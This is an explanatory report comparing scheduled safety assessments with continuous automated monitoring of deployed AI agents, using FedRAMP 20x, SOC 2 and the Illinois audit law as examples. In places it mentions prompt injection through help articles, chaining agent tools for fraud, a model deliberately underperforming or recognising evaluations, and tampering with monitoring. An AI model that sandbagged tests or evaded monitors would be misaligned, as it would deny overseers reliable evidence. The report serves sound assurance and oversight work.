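# Point-in-time safety assessments and continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems

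## What an assessment covers and how a deployment drifts away from it

A safety assessment examines whether an AI system can cause harm in the setting where people use it. The assessor, who may work for the company that runs the system or come from outside, reads settings and documents, tries the system on difficult inputs, and writes down findings. In a point-in-time assessment, those findings describe the system on one date or over one fixed period. The system keeps changing afterwards as its operators edit it, its suppliers update their parts of it, and its users bring new requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, warns that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". Payment companies and cloud engineers faced the same problem earlier, and much of the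 measured evidence comes from them.

An assessment covers more than the AI model. Srivastava (2026) observes in *R-BED*, an evaluation method that nobody has yet tested in practice, that a decision to deploy concerns a whole system: a model with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and surroundings. The deployed configuration is everything on that list that determines how the system runs in use. Two companies that buy the same product can face very different risks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent that has read-only access in a closed test environment with the same agent holding credentials for a bank's live systems.

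### A customer-support agent on the day of its assessment

A hypothetical online retailer has a customer-support AI agent on its website. An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software as well as write replies. This agent uses one model, which the retailer rents from an AI developer, one set of written instructions, and 20 tools, which are outside functions the agent can call. Some tools only read information, such as customer records or help articles, while others write, by opening a case, changing a delivery address or issuing a refund. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for business agents, labels its customer-support tools the same way, with "fetch customer" as a reading tool and "create case" as a writing one. An assessor cares about the label because a misused reading tool can leak data, while a misused writing tool can alter a record or move money.

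An assessor who examines the agent on 1 March would record roughly the following.

| Item | What the assessor writes down | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and exact version | The AI developer; the retailer, by switching |
| Instructions | Full text, with a version number | The retailer |
| Connected tools | All 20: description, accepted inputs, reading or writing | The retailer; outside suppliers of tools |
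| Permissions | The credentials each tool uses and what they open | The retailer; the owners of the systems behind the tools |
| Data sources | Help articles, customer records, memory kept from earlier conversations | Staff, customers, the agent itself |
| Safeguards | A separate program blocks refunds above €100 unless a person approves | The retailer |
| Surroundings | Hosting service, software around the model, the person responsible | The hosting company; the retailer |

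The table follows the items that Hsu and colleagues want on file for every agent. They also want a record of when the configuration was in force. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a similar record as a bill of materials, the parts list that manufacturers keep. A company can sign such a record, archive it and compare it with later versions.

The record describes what the agent is connected to, but the assessor has to test how it behaves, and the findings are narrower than they look. Srivastava describes an invented refund agent much like this one. A tester forces 60 attempts at a refund above the limit, and none goes through. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate still extends to 6 per cent. To lower that upper bound to one in a thousand, the tester would need about 3,000 or more attempts with no such refund. Even then, the result would hold only for the version, conditions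 and period tested.

### Baseline, drift and the vocabulary of cloud security

When the retailer approves the agent, the record of 1 March becomes its baseline, the assessed and approved configuration against which later states can be compared. Computer security has long used the term. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *baseline configuration* as a set of specifications "formally reviewed and agreed on at a given point in time", which may be changed only through a change-control procedure. Change control is the harder condition to meet for an AI agent, because the retailer's procedure does not bind the model's developer. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-2*, also requires new baselines as systems change over time.

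Drift is any difference that arises between the baseline and the live system, whether or not it is harmful or intended. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions counts as drift, and so does the disappearance of the €100 limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) takes the cautious view that each model update, data refresh or new tool may alter the risk and so invalidate fixed evidence. Someone then has to check whether it did.

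Continuous monitoring means automated checks of the live system that repeat at short intervals or run all the time. Security standards use "continuous" more loosely. NIST's *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* entry defines it as often enough to support decisions about risk, so a quarterly check of something that rarely changes could qualify.

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from cloud computing, where companies rent machines and storage from a provider and control them through thousands of settings. Cloud security posture management software checks a cloud account's settings against security rules, such as a ban on public access to customer files, and reports violations. With infrastructure as code, engineers write the settings they want in files, and a tool compares the files with the live account and makes changes until the two match. They often stop matching, which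 *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) attributes to faults during set-up, automatic updates, and emergency repairs that engineers make by hand without updating the files.

A posture tool compares the live account with general rules, whereas a drift check compares it with the owner's own files. A setting can therefore match its file and still break a rule, if the file was wrong from the start. For example, the principle of least privilege holds that a person or program should have only the permissions its work requires. The retailer's help-article tool only needs to read articles. If its credential also gave access to the payroll on 1 March, and the assessor missed it, the agent has a fault even though it hasn't drifted.

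The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard that AI agents use to find and call connected tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Programs called MCP servers offer the tools. The application running the agent requests a server's list of tools and receives a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs for each one. The model uses these descriptions to choose a tool. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol, that anyone who can rewrite a description can therefore influence what the agent does without changing any program code.

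### Four ways a finding expires

Suppose that the assessor's findings on the retailer's agent were all correct on 1 March.

The retailer itself may change the deployment. In March a support manager adds a sentence to the instructions so that the agent can offer vouchers to angry customers. In April an engineer working on an outage lets the customer-record tool write as well as read, and forgets to undo it. By June the agent has 23 tools. Each change had a reason, but nobody at the retailer decided that the agent should be able to overwrite customer records. Hsu and colleagues describe how a deployment that stayed within its limits at one moment can exceed them later "without any explicit institutional decision". Srivastava treats every intervention, even an improvement, as a new claim that needs its own evidence. This includes adding a human review step, because the reviewers may approve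 whatever reaches them.

Even if the retailer changes nothing, the AI developer may update the model, or the firm behind the delivery-tracking tool may rename a field in its replies. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, argue that agents built by office staff are especially exposed to such changes, because an agent looks like a spreadsheet to its makers but depends on a chain of outside services. They describe an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company that had begun to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, no one could answer.

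MCP also allows a tool to change without notice to the applications that use it. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server's set of tools may change over time. A server that supports change notices "should" send them, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement, and only to applications that have subscribed. The notices cover changes to the list of tools, where each entry holds a tool's name, description and input format but not the program behind it. The supplier of the retailer's refund tool could therefore rewrite that program without changing the entry. Shen and colleagues list such a change of behaviour after an initial audit as a threat, which they call a "rug pull".

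Users and data change too. The retailer opens in a second country, and customers write in a language that the assessor never tried. Staff add 300 help articles, one of them copied from a website that contains hidden instructions. An agent with a memory also carries material from one conversation to the next, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this accumulation, together with outside inputs, as the reason an agent in operation may no longer behave as it did when approved. An agent can also become wrong because its data stays the same. If the retailer shortens its returns period and nobody updates the agent's copy of the policy, the agent keeps giving the answer that was right in March.

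Finally, someone may discover a new attack while nothing in the system changes. In 2025 a public notice, CVE-2025-6514, disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used package for connecting to MCP servers. A malicious server could use a specially crafted web address in the login step to run arbitrary commands on the user's machine. Shen and colleagues put the number of affected developer environments in the hundreds of thousands. If the retailer's agent had used that package, the flaw would already have been present during the assessment, and the agent's configuration would have been the same the day before the notice and the day after. A comparison with the baseline would therefore have found no drift. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, also lists newly discovered hazards among the ways a deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure.

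### How common faults are, how fast they arise and how long they last

People who say that deployments "drift constantly" or that "most systems are misconfigured" often confuse three quantities. Prevalence is the share of systems, tools or settings that have a fault on a given day. The drift rate is the number of new differences from the baseline that arise in a given period. Safety assessors mostly want to count the harmful ones. Repair time is how long a fault lasts from when it arises until somebody removes it, including the time before anyone notices it.

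If conditions stay steady for long enough, simple arithmetic connects them:

average number of faults present = new faults per month × average months that each one lasts

If four faults a month arise among the retailer's 20 tools and each lasts half a month, two tools are faulty on an average day, a prevalence of 10 per cent. If only one fault arises every six months but each lasts a year, the prevalence is the same. An assessor who visits once a year will find about two faults in either case. But in the first case 48 faults arise during the year and the assessor misses nearly all of them, while in the second only two arise and the assessor finds about that many.

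A survey of prevalence alone therefore cannot show how quickly an assessment goes out of date, because it also counts faults that were present on the first day, like the help-article tool with access to the payroll. A long repair time is just as ambiguous, because the owner may have known about the fault for months without fixing it. Remedies also act on different terms of the product. Stricter control over who may edit the agent lowers the number of new faults, while more frequent checking mainly shortens the time each one lasts, provided someone acts on the results. Levy and Berger note that more frequent checking cuts the delay before detection but adds cost and operational noise.

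### Where the three positions part

Supporters of scheduled assessment want independent people to examine the whole deployment in depth at fixed intervals. Supporters of continuous monitoring want automated checks on the live system, because a fault can arise and do damage between assessments. Supporters of reassessment on change would let an approval stand until there is a reassessment trigger, a change defined in advance as large enough to require a new assessment.

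Few writers hold any of these positions alone. Brundage and colleagues would use periodic deep assessments for governance and safety culture, which change slowly; event-triggered reviews for new releases and serious incidents; and automated monitoring for configuration drift. Writers still disagree about how much weight each method should carry, and the answer depends largely on facts. One is how fast deployments drift, which has been measured for payment controls, cloud settings and agents' tools. Another is which changes monitoring can detect, since a newly discovered attack may leave no difference to find. These facts affect how often an assessor needs to return. All three positions also depend on the detection rate of some instrument, whether a scanner that reads settings or a test of the agent's behaviour. The detection rate is the share of real faults that the instrument finds. If it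 is low on live systems, running the instrument every hour will mostly repeat the same wrong result.

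## The case for scheduled assessments by independent assessors

A company that checks its own AI system chooses what to look for, judges the results and stands to lose from bad ones. Supporters of scheduled assessments therefore want an outsider to assess the system, with access to unpublished company material, and sign the findings. They can accept that deployments change over time, but argue that a thorough yearly examination still reveals things about the people, procedures and weak points behind a system that the company's own checks, however frequent, tend to miss.

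### From scope to expiry date

Suppose that the online retailer hires an outside firm to assess its customer-support agent. The two first agree on the scope, which sets out the systems, risks and period the firm will examine and what it will leave out. A badly chosen scope can mislead readers even when every finding is correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and give as one example an audit that finds a company's best-known product well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier internal tool. The retailer might also have a warehouse agent that uses the same refund tool without the €100 limit, which an assessment of only the support agent would miss. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope after the work has begun.

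The assessor then records the baseline and confirms that it matches the system customers use, because a test copy may have a stricter filter or lack one of the tools.

The assessor next takes a sample, because nobody can read a year of conversations and refunds. A small sample will usually reveal frequent lapses by the company but can easily miss occasional ones. Suppose the agent issued 2,000 refunds above €100, each of which needed a person's approval, and the assessor draws 25 of them at random. If one refund in ten lacks approval, the sample has about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one such refund. If one in fifty lacks it, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, and the assessor would need a sample of roughly 150 to raise it to 95 per cent.

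The assessor also tests the agent directly, for instance by trying to persuade it to exceed the refund limit or by planting hidden instructions in a help article. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can change the pass mark afterwards. The assessor then sends the draft findings to the retailer, which can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. The assessor keeps these responses on file.

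The final report sets out the scope, exclusions, conclusions and reasoning. It also states a level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the work can support, and the conditions under which the conclusions hold. The finding on refunds might stand for 12 months or until the retailer changes the model or the refund tool, whichever comes first. Brundage and colleagues concede that the field has not yet agreed which changes should end a finding early.

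### What SOC 2 reports cover

A report's value depends heavily on whether it describes one day or a whole year, and security auditors have separate names for the two kinds. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A control is a measure that prevents or catches a failure, such as requiring a person to approve large refunds. Customers often demand a SOC 2 report before they buy software or cloud services.

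For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks whether the controls suit the risks and were in place on a specific date. The audit firm TrustNet warns its clients that this "does not prove sustained execution". A Type 2 report covers a period, commonly 12 months, though Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives a range of six to 18 months. The auditor examines everything a Type 1 report covers and also tests whether the controls worked throughout the period. As part of a Type 2 report, the US Department of Labor (2022) also lists a written assertion by the company's managers that their description of the system was accurate for the whole period.

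In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor samples the employees who left during the period and checks that the company revoked each one's access and recorded doing so. A Type 1 auditor would confirm only that a procedure for departing staff existed.

In the retailer's case, a Type 1 report dated 1 March would not cover the April change, when an engineer let the customer-record tool write as well as read. An auditor preparing a Type 2 report for the year from 1 March would sample changes to the tools' permissions and ask who approved them and whether anyone reversed the temporary ones. That sample might include the April change, but the report would appear about a year after the mistake, and the tool could have overwritten customer records in the meantime.

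### What an outside assessor adds

The case for independent assessors rests on incentives. AI developers compete on capability and speed while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. But hiring an outsider does not remove the conflict. Outside auditors failed at Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, and Brundage and colleagues link such failures to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the current fee does not depend on the result. These cases show that both arrangements can fail badly, but because they were picked from long histories as famous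 disasters, they do not show how often either one fails.

A stronger argument is that assessors can examine a system in more depth than automated checks can. The US government's FedRAMP 20x programme for approving cloud services relies heavily on automated checks, which can confirm that a setting has the right value. They are much less able to establish whether the person who approves tool changes has time to read them, or whether the manager responsible for safety can actually stop a release. An assessor can interview both people and compare their answers with the decision records. An assessor can also notice when parts that are safe separately are unsafe together. Suppose one of the retailer's tools changes a delivery address and another replaces a lost parcel. Each has the right permissions, so a check of the settings would pass both, but a thief could get free goods by persuading the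 agent to use one after the other.

Finding that combination takes adversarial search, in which testers try to make the system fail instead of checking it against a list of requirements. Companies have long paid penetration testers to break into their computers this way, often by combining several minor weaknesses into a serious one. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill, so a clean result from a weak team is little evidence that the system is safe. The advantage may also be temporary, because as AI agents get better at finding flaws, an operator could run part of this search every night instead of waiting for a yearly visit.

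Scheduled assessment also gives outsiders a named person to hold responsible. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing in which requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved the results. If assessors apply the same criteria every year, a buyer or regulator can see whether unapproved changes are becoming rarer at one company, or compare two companies. Such comparisons are not yet fully possible in AI auditing, because no detailed set of criteria is generally accepted. Repeating the same tests is also a problem in AI, because a developer that obtains the questions can train its model on them.

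### The Illinois audit law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York also regulate such developers, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

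The auditor examines whether the developer has met the Act's requirements on safety frameworks. The developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and responds to incidents. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack.

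The audit report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls in detail, including which senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
- the methods of the audit and the information that the auditor reviewed;
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest, with the lead auditor's signature.

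Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit may face a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more.

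The law leaves two large gaps. The developer writes its own framework and the Act does not require the auditor to test a model, so an honest auditor could report full compliance with a weak framework. The Act also doesn't specify whether the audit must cover a single date or the whole year, as a Type 2 report would. It refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are still being developed for AI. The retailer's agent falls outside the law because the retailer doesn't train models.

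### Government testing before release

Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute, test some leading models before release and have run joint tests. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", and CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships.

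A release, rather than a calendar date, prompts these tests, but they otherwise fit the position because outside experts examine one version in depth at one time. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. This is some of the most direct evidence that outside assessment of AI has an effect. It does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many problems the testers missed, and it concerns the model before customers connect it to anything. Brundage and colleagues also found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments were one-off exercises and companies often updated their systems without giving the assessors access again.

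The American arrangements are also hard for outsiders to judge. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported in June that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Without knowing the criteria, a buyer cannot tell what a passed test means or compare two models that passed.

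CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence, but a testing body run from the White House would be free only from commercial influence.

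### How deep an audit would have to go

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues goes well beyond the Illinois law and the government tests. Brundage has a stake in the idea because he leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits and launched alongside the proposal (Fortune, 2026). Brundage and colleagues are nevertheless frank about what audits miss. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

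| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months at least | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
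| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, did one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. At those two levels, the auditor has permanent access instead of visiting on a schedule. So even leading advocates of independent audits do not think that periodic visits alone can support high confidence.

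### Is the report stale on arrival?

If the assessor finishes testing the retailer's agent in March and delivers the report in May, by then the agent has new instructions and a tool with excessive permissions. Critics conclude that the reader is paying for a description of a system that no longer exists.

Defenders reply that a good audit examines the process that keeps the controls in place. The assessor asks who may change a tool's permissions, who reviews the change, and how the company undoes emergency repairs. If records from the past year show that staff reversed every temporary permission within a day, a reader has some reason to expect them to do the same with the next one, even though the assessor will never see it. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley similarly sees the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how companies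 manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended.

This is a good reply for changes that the retailer makes itself. It is weaker when a supplier rewrites the program behind a tool or someone discovers a new attack, because those events don't go through the retailer's approval procedure. The process would have to include monitoring for them, and the audit would then partly be an audit of that monitoring. The reply also depends on the assumption that a process that worked during the audited year will keep working after the auditor leaves. Verizon's data on payment companies are directly relevant to that assumption.

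### Tidying up before the auditor comes

A company that knows the date of the visit can prepare for it. The retailer's staff might spend February removing old credentials and restoring the refund limit, and then become less careful in April. A Type 1 report is especially easy to prepare for because it covers only a single day.

Some of this tidying is useful. A fault removed in the yearly clean-up has lasted at most 12 months, whereas without a visit it might have stayed for years. A Type 2 audit also makes preparation harder, because staff tidying records in February cannot add an approval that nobody gave the previous April without forging it. That would be fraud, but auditors at the two lower levels would probably not detect it. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4.

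Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a further difficulty with AI, the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. An AI developer could likewise tune a model to the tests the developer expects, and a model may itself deliberately underperform during an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors keep their questions secret, run the tests where the company cannot watch, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. These precautions make it harder for a company to prepare a model for the test, but they are much less effective against a model that can recognise a test from its content. An assessor who suspects this would have to compare the test results with records of what the agent did for real customers.

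## The case for continuous automated checks

Supporters of continuous monitoring want to detect changes that happen between assessments. A nightly comparison of the retailer's tool permissions with the baseline would have revealed the customer-record tool's new write access by the next morning, instead of leaving it for an assessor to find the following March.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets the cloud services that US federal agencies use, has the most developed official version of this position. Its new approval route, FedRAMP 20x, relies mainly on evidence from automated checks that a company runs on its own service every few days. OpenAI, Perplexity and other AI companies have used this route, although it covers the security of cloud services rather than the behaviour of AI models.

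### Why FedRAMP gave up on the older route

Under the older route, called Rev5, a company writes a long description of how it meets each security control on a government list. An outside firm assesses the service, and a federal agency sponsors the application. After approval, the firm returns every year to examine some of the controls. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lists the controls that need a yearly examination and allows up to three years for the rest. Assessors have traditionally examined the rest in rotation, so a control that fails just after it is examined could go almost three years before an outsider checks it again. Companies also submitted monitoring files every month, but these mostly covered publicly listed software flaws and would usually not have shown a tool with excessive permissions.

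The route was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, when final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. A company that updates its software every week will change the service many times while it waits for authorisation.

The long documents also did not always answer basic questions. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that federal reviewers could not vouch for GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers, and FedRAMP approved the product anyway. The case is evidence against relying on written descriptions, but automating evidence collection would not prevent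 FedRAMP from choosing to approve a product without the evidence its reviewers wanted.

FedRAMP wrote in a draft standard, *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard*, that changing a system and then waiting for a separate team to audit it "simply takes too long and costs too much". It wanted the engineers who make changes to build the checks into their normal work. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

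### Indicators, evidence and intervals

A company on the 20x route works from Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of results it should be able to demonstrate. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes, for example, that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs, and that the company logs and monitors changes to the service. The company decides how to achieve each result and what to measure, and records these decisions in a Security Decision Record. FedRAMP's guidance page, also called *Key Security Indicators*, explains that a control defines a protection, while an indicator should provide measurements showing that the protection works. FedRAMP usually sets no target number.

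The evidence has to be machine-readable where FedRAMP has published a format for it. The format is JSON, which is text structured for programs to read. An agency with 50 suppliers could then load all their files and list every overdue repair without reading 50 reports.

Persistent validation means repeatedly checking the live service against the indicators. The company tests whether its resources are operating as its stated goals require. It tests machine-based resources, such as servers and accounts, at different intervals from other resources, such as staff procedures. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* set these intervals for the pilots. The Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched on 24 June 2026, made the pilots a permanent programme and renamed the security levels, with Class B replacing Low and Class C replacing Moderate. Class A is a new entry level, open to companies with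 a recent assessment of another kind, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Class D, for the most sensitive uses, does not yet operate under 20x, though FedRAMP published draft requirements for a pilot in October.

| | Pilot rules | Consolidated Rules for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based resources | At least every 7 days (Low) or 3 days (Moderate) | At least every 7 days (Class B) or 3 days (Class C); monthly recommended for Class A; no figure for Class D |
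| Other resources | At least every 3 months | At least every 3 months |
| Failures | Faults found by the checks, and failures of the checks themselves, count as vulnerabilities | The same, and an out-of-date statement in the company's records counts too |
| Screenshots | Assessors may not rely on them, except to test the process that produces them | A note tells assessors not to simply review documents or screenshots |

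The main intervals in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) are therefore the same as in the pilots, but the rule on screenshots is less strict. Amendments on 13 October mostly changed which older controls correspond to each rule and did not affect the intervals. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), the number of indicators fell from 60 to 46, mainly because ten became ordinary rules. More than 150 such rules apply in addition to the indicators. The rules on detection and response become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

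Some of these checks are not strictly continuous. Companies may check only a sample of resources that are effectively identical. FedRAMP's intervals for searching every resource that is likely to drift, a month for Class B and 14 days for Class C, are only recommendations. The machine checks are still far more frequent than under Rev5, which requires the equivalent checks once a month for Class C.

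### One indicator from rule to repair

Suppose the retailer packages its customer-support agent as a cloud service for federal agencies and obtains a Class C certification. One indicator, Automating Configuration Management, calls for automated management of machine settings and persistent review for drift.

The retailer first turns this into something a program can test. It keeps the approved permissions of all 20 tools in a file, and its stated goal is that every live permission matches the file. For Class C, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods for each indicator. The retailer's first method reads the live permissions and compares them with the file. The second uses the customer-record tool's credential to try to overwrite a dummy record, and passes if the system refuses. Similarly, FedRAMP says a company should confirm both that its firewall's blocking rules exist and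 that they block traffic.

On 10 April an engineer working on an outage gives the customer-record tool write permission. By 13 April at the latest, both checks have run and failed. The retailer now has a vulnerability to record, even though its software has no known flaw and nobody has attacked it. The retailer notes when and how it found the fault, then estimates how badly the fault could affect an agency and whether an attacker could reach it from the internet and probably exploit it. Both are likely, because members of the public talk to this agent online.

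The repair deadline depends on the fault's impact rating, where 5 is the most severe. For a reachable and probably exploitable fault in a Class C service, FedRAMP recommends reducing the impact within two days of the evaluation for a rating of 5, four days for a 4, and 16 days for a 3. The retailer rates this fault a 4. An engineer reinstalls the approved permissions from the file, reruns both checks and records that they passed.

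The fault lasts at most a week plus the time spent on evaluation, from the mistake to the repair. If one such fault arises each month, the system has an average of about 0.25 faults at any time. With only a yearly assessment, each fault would go undetected for about six months on average, and the system would have about six faults at any time, even if the retailer fixed each one as soon as the assessor found it.

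These figures assume that the checks run and work. If the checking program's password expires and it stops running, its last result may continue to show a pass for months. FedRAMP therefore treats a failure of the checks as a vulnerability, which the retailer must find and repair like any other.

### What is left for the independent assessor

An outside assessor still reviews Classes B, C and D every year, but now mainly judges the checks. The pilot rules required assessors to examine whether the automated and human checks were effective, complete and trustworthy, covered every resource on the company's list, and consistently produced the security result the company promised. Under the 2026 rules, the assessor must confirm that each protection matches its description and has the intended effect, reading the underlying code where appropriate.

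At the retailer, an assessor might read the comparison program and find that it takes its list of tools from an old file with 18 entries. The program would never check the two missing tools, so it would never flag them. Checking every hour would not help, and neither would a second automated method that used the same list. An assessor who examined only a year of passing results could miss the problem. A stronger test would be to plant a fault and see whether the alarm goes off, although this raises the wider problem of how to test the checks on a live system.

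FedRAMP changed its position on scheduled assessment while writing its rules. The draft standard would have required an assessment every 12 months for Low services and every nine months for Moderate ones, but assessors would normally have examined only significant changes since the previous assessment. The final rules allow up to a year between assessments for both Class B and Class C, and require the assessor to cover every indicator. FedRAMP, the leading official example of continuous monitoring, therefore also includes a full yearly assessment.

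FedRAMP's rules for new applicants give some idea of how long it expects evidence to stay current. The company must have checked its own application within the previous seven days, and the independent assessment must be no more than three months old. An assessor can update an older assessment by reviewing what has changed, but after nine months the company needs a new one.

### Results of the two pilots

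FedRAMP tried the approach on low-risk services first. It opened submissions on 30 May 2025 and in late July approved the first services, which FedRAMP (2025) named as Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta. It received 26 complete applications but, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, finished reviewing only 13 during the pilot, which ended in September. The applications ranged from very good to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP's director told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the programme had too few staff for the number of submissions and that too many submissions were not good enough.

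The second pilot, at the Moderate level, was open only to selected companies. FedRAMP aimed for 10 authorisations between mid-October and mid-December 2025, but a government shutdown delayed the start until 18 November. FedRAMP (2026) reported 14 qualifying applications. The first group, limited to three companies, received authorisations on 6 March 2026, and six more companies had them by 27 April. Reviews went faster when companies clearly defined what would count as a failed check and when the assessor had reviewed the checking code. Assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be.

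The permanent programme has moved slowly so far. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that Perplexity had become the first company with a full Class C certification. There were also seven Class A certifications, while the Class B and other Class C certifications dated from the pilots. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process.

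These results show that companies can build such checks and that FedRAMP can sometimes review them much faster than it used to review documents. They are weaker evidence that the services became safer. FedRAMP concluded that the first pilot improved "confidence and overall security", but its recaps contain no count of the faults that either route caught or missed. The participants were also unusual, since the largest group of applications in the first pilot came from makers of compliance software, who should find automated compliance easier than most companies do. One impression from the second pilot was that participants no longer had to race to finish paperwork just before an audit, which bears on the problem of tidying up before a visit.

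### The priority route for AI services

In August 2025 FedRAMP began to give priority to certain AI services. FedRAMP (2025) limited this to conversational AI for routine use by federal workers and set five criteria:

- features that large organisations need, such as single sign-on and access based on a person's role;
- a guarantee that customers' data stays separate and protected;
- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers;
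- availability through a standard government purchasing scheme;
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

None of the criteria concern the model's behaviour, so a service could qualify without any test of whether users can get it to reveal private records or whether its answers are reliable.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorisation by early November 2025, and FedRAMP's marketplace lists ChatGPT as certified as of 9 January 2026. It now has a pilot certification at Class C. OpenAI says its authorisation also covers the programming interface that agencies can use to build their own software on its models. If an agency used the interface to build an AI agent like the retailer's, it would add its own instructions, tools and permissions, and OpenAI's checks on its own service would not show whether the agency had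 set those correctly.

### Only what a program can measure

Critics object that automated checks push attention towards whatever is easy to count. The Class C rule, for example, requires two automated methods for every indicator, and one indicator is that the company continually reviews and demonstrates its executives' support for security. A program could count the meetings at which executives discussed security, but it would have more trouble establishing whether they would delay a profitable release for security reasons.

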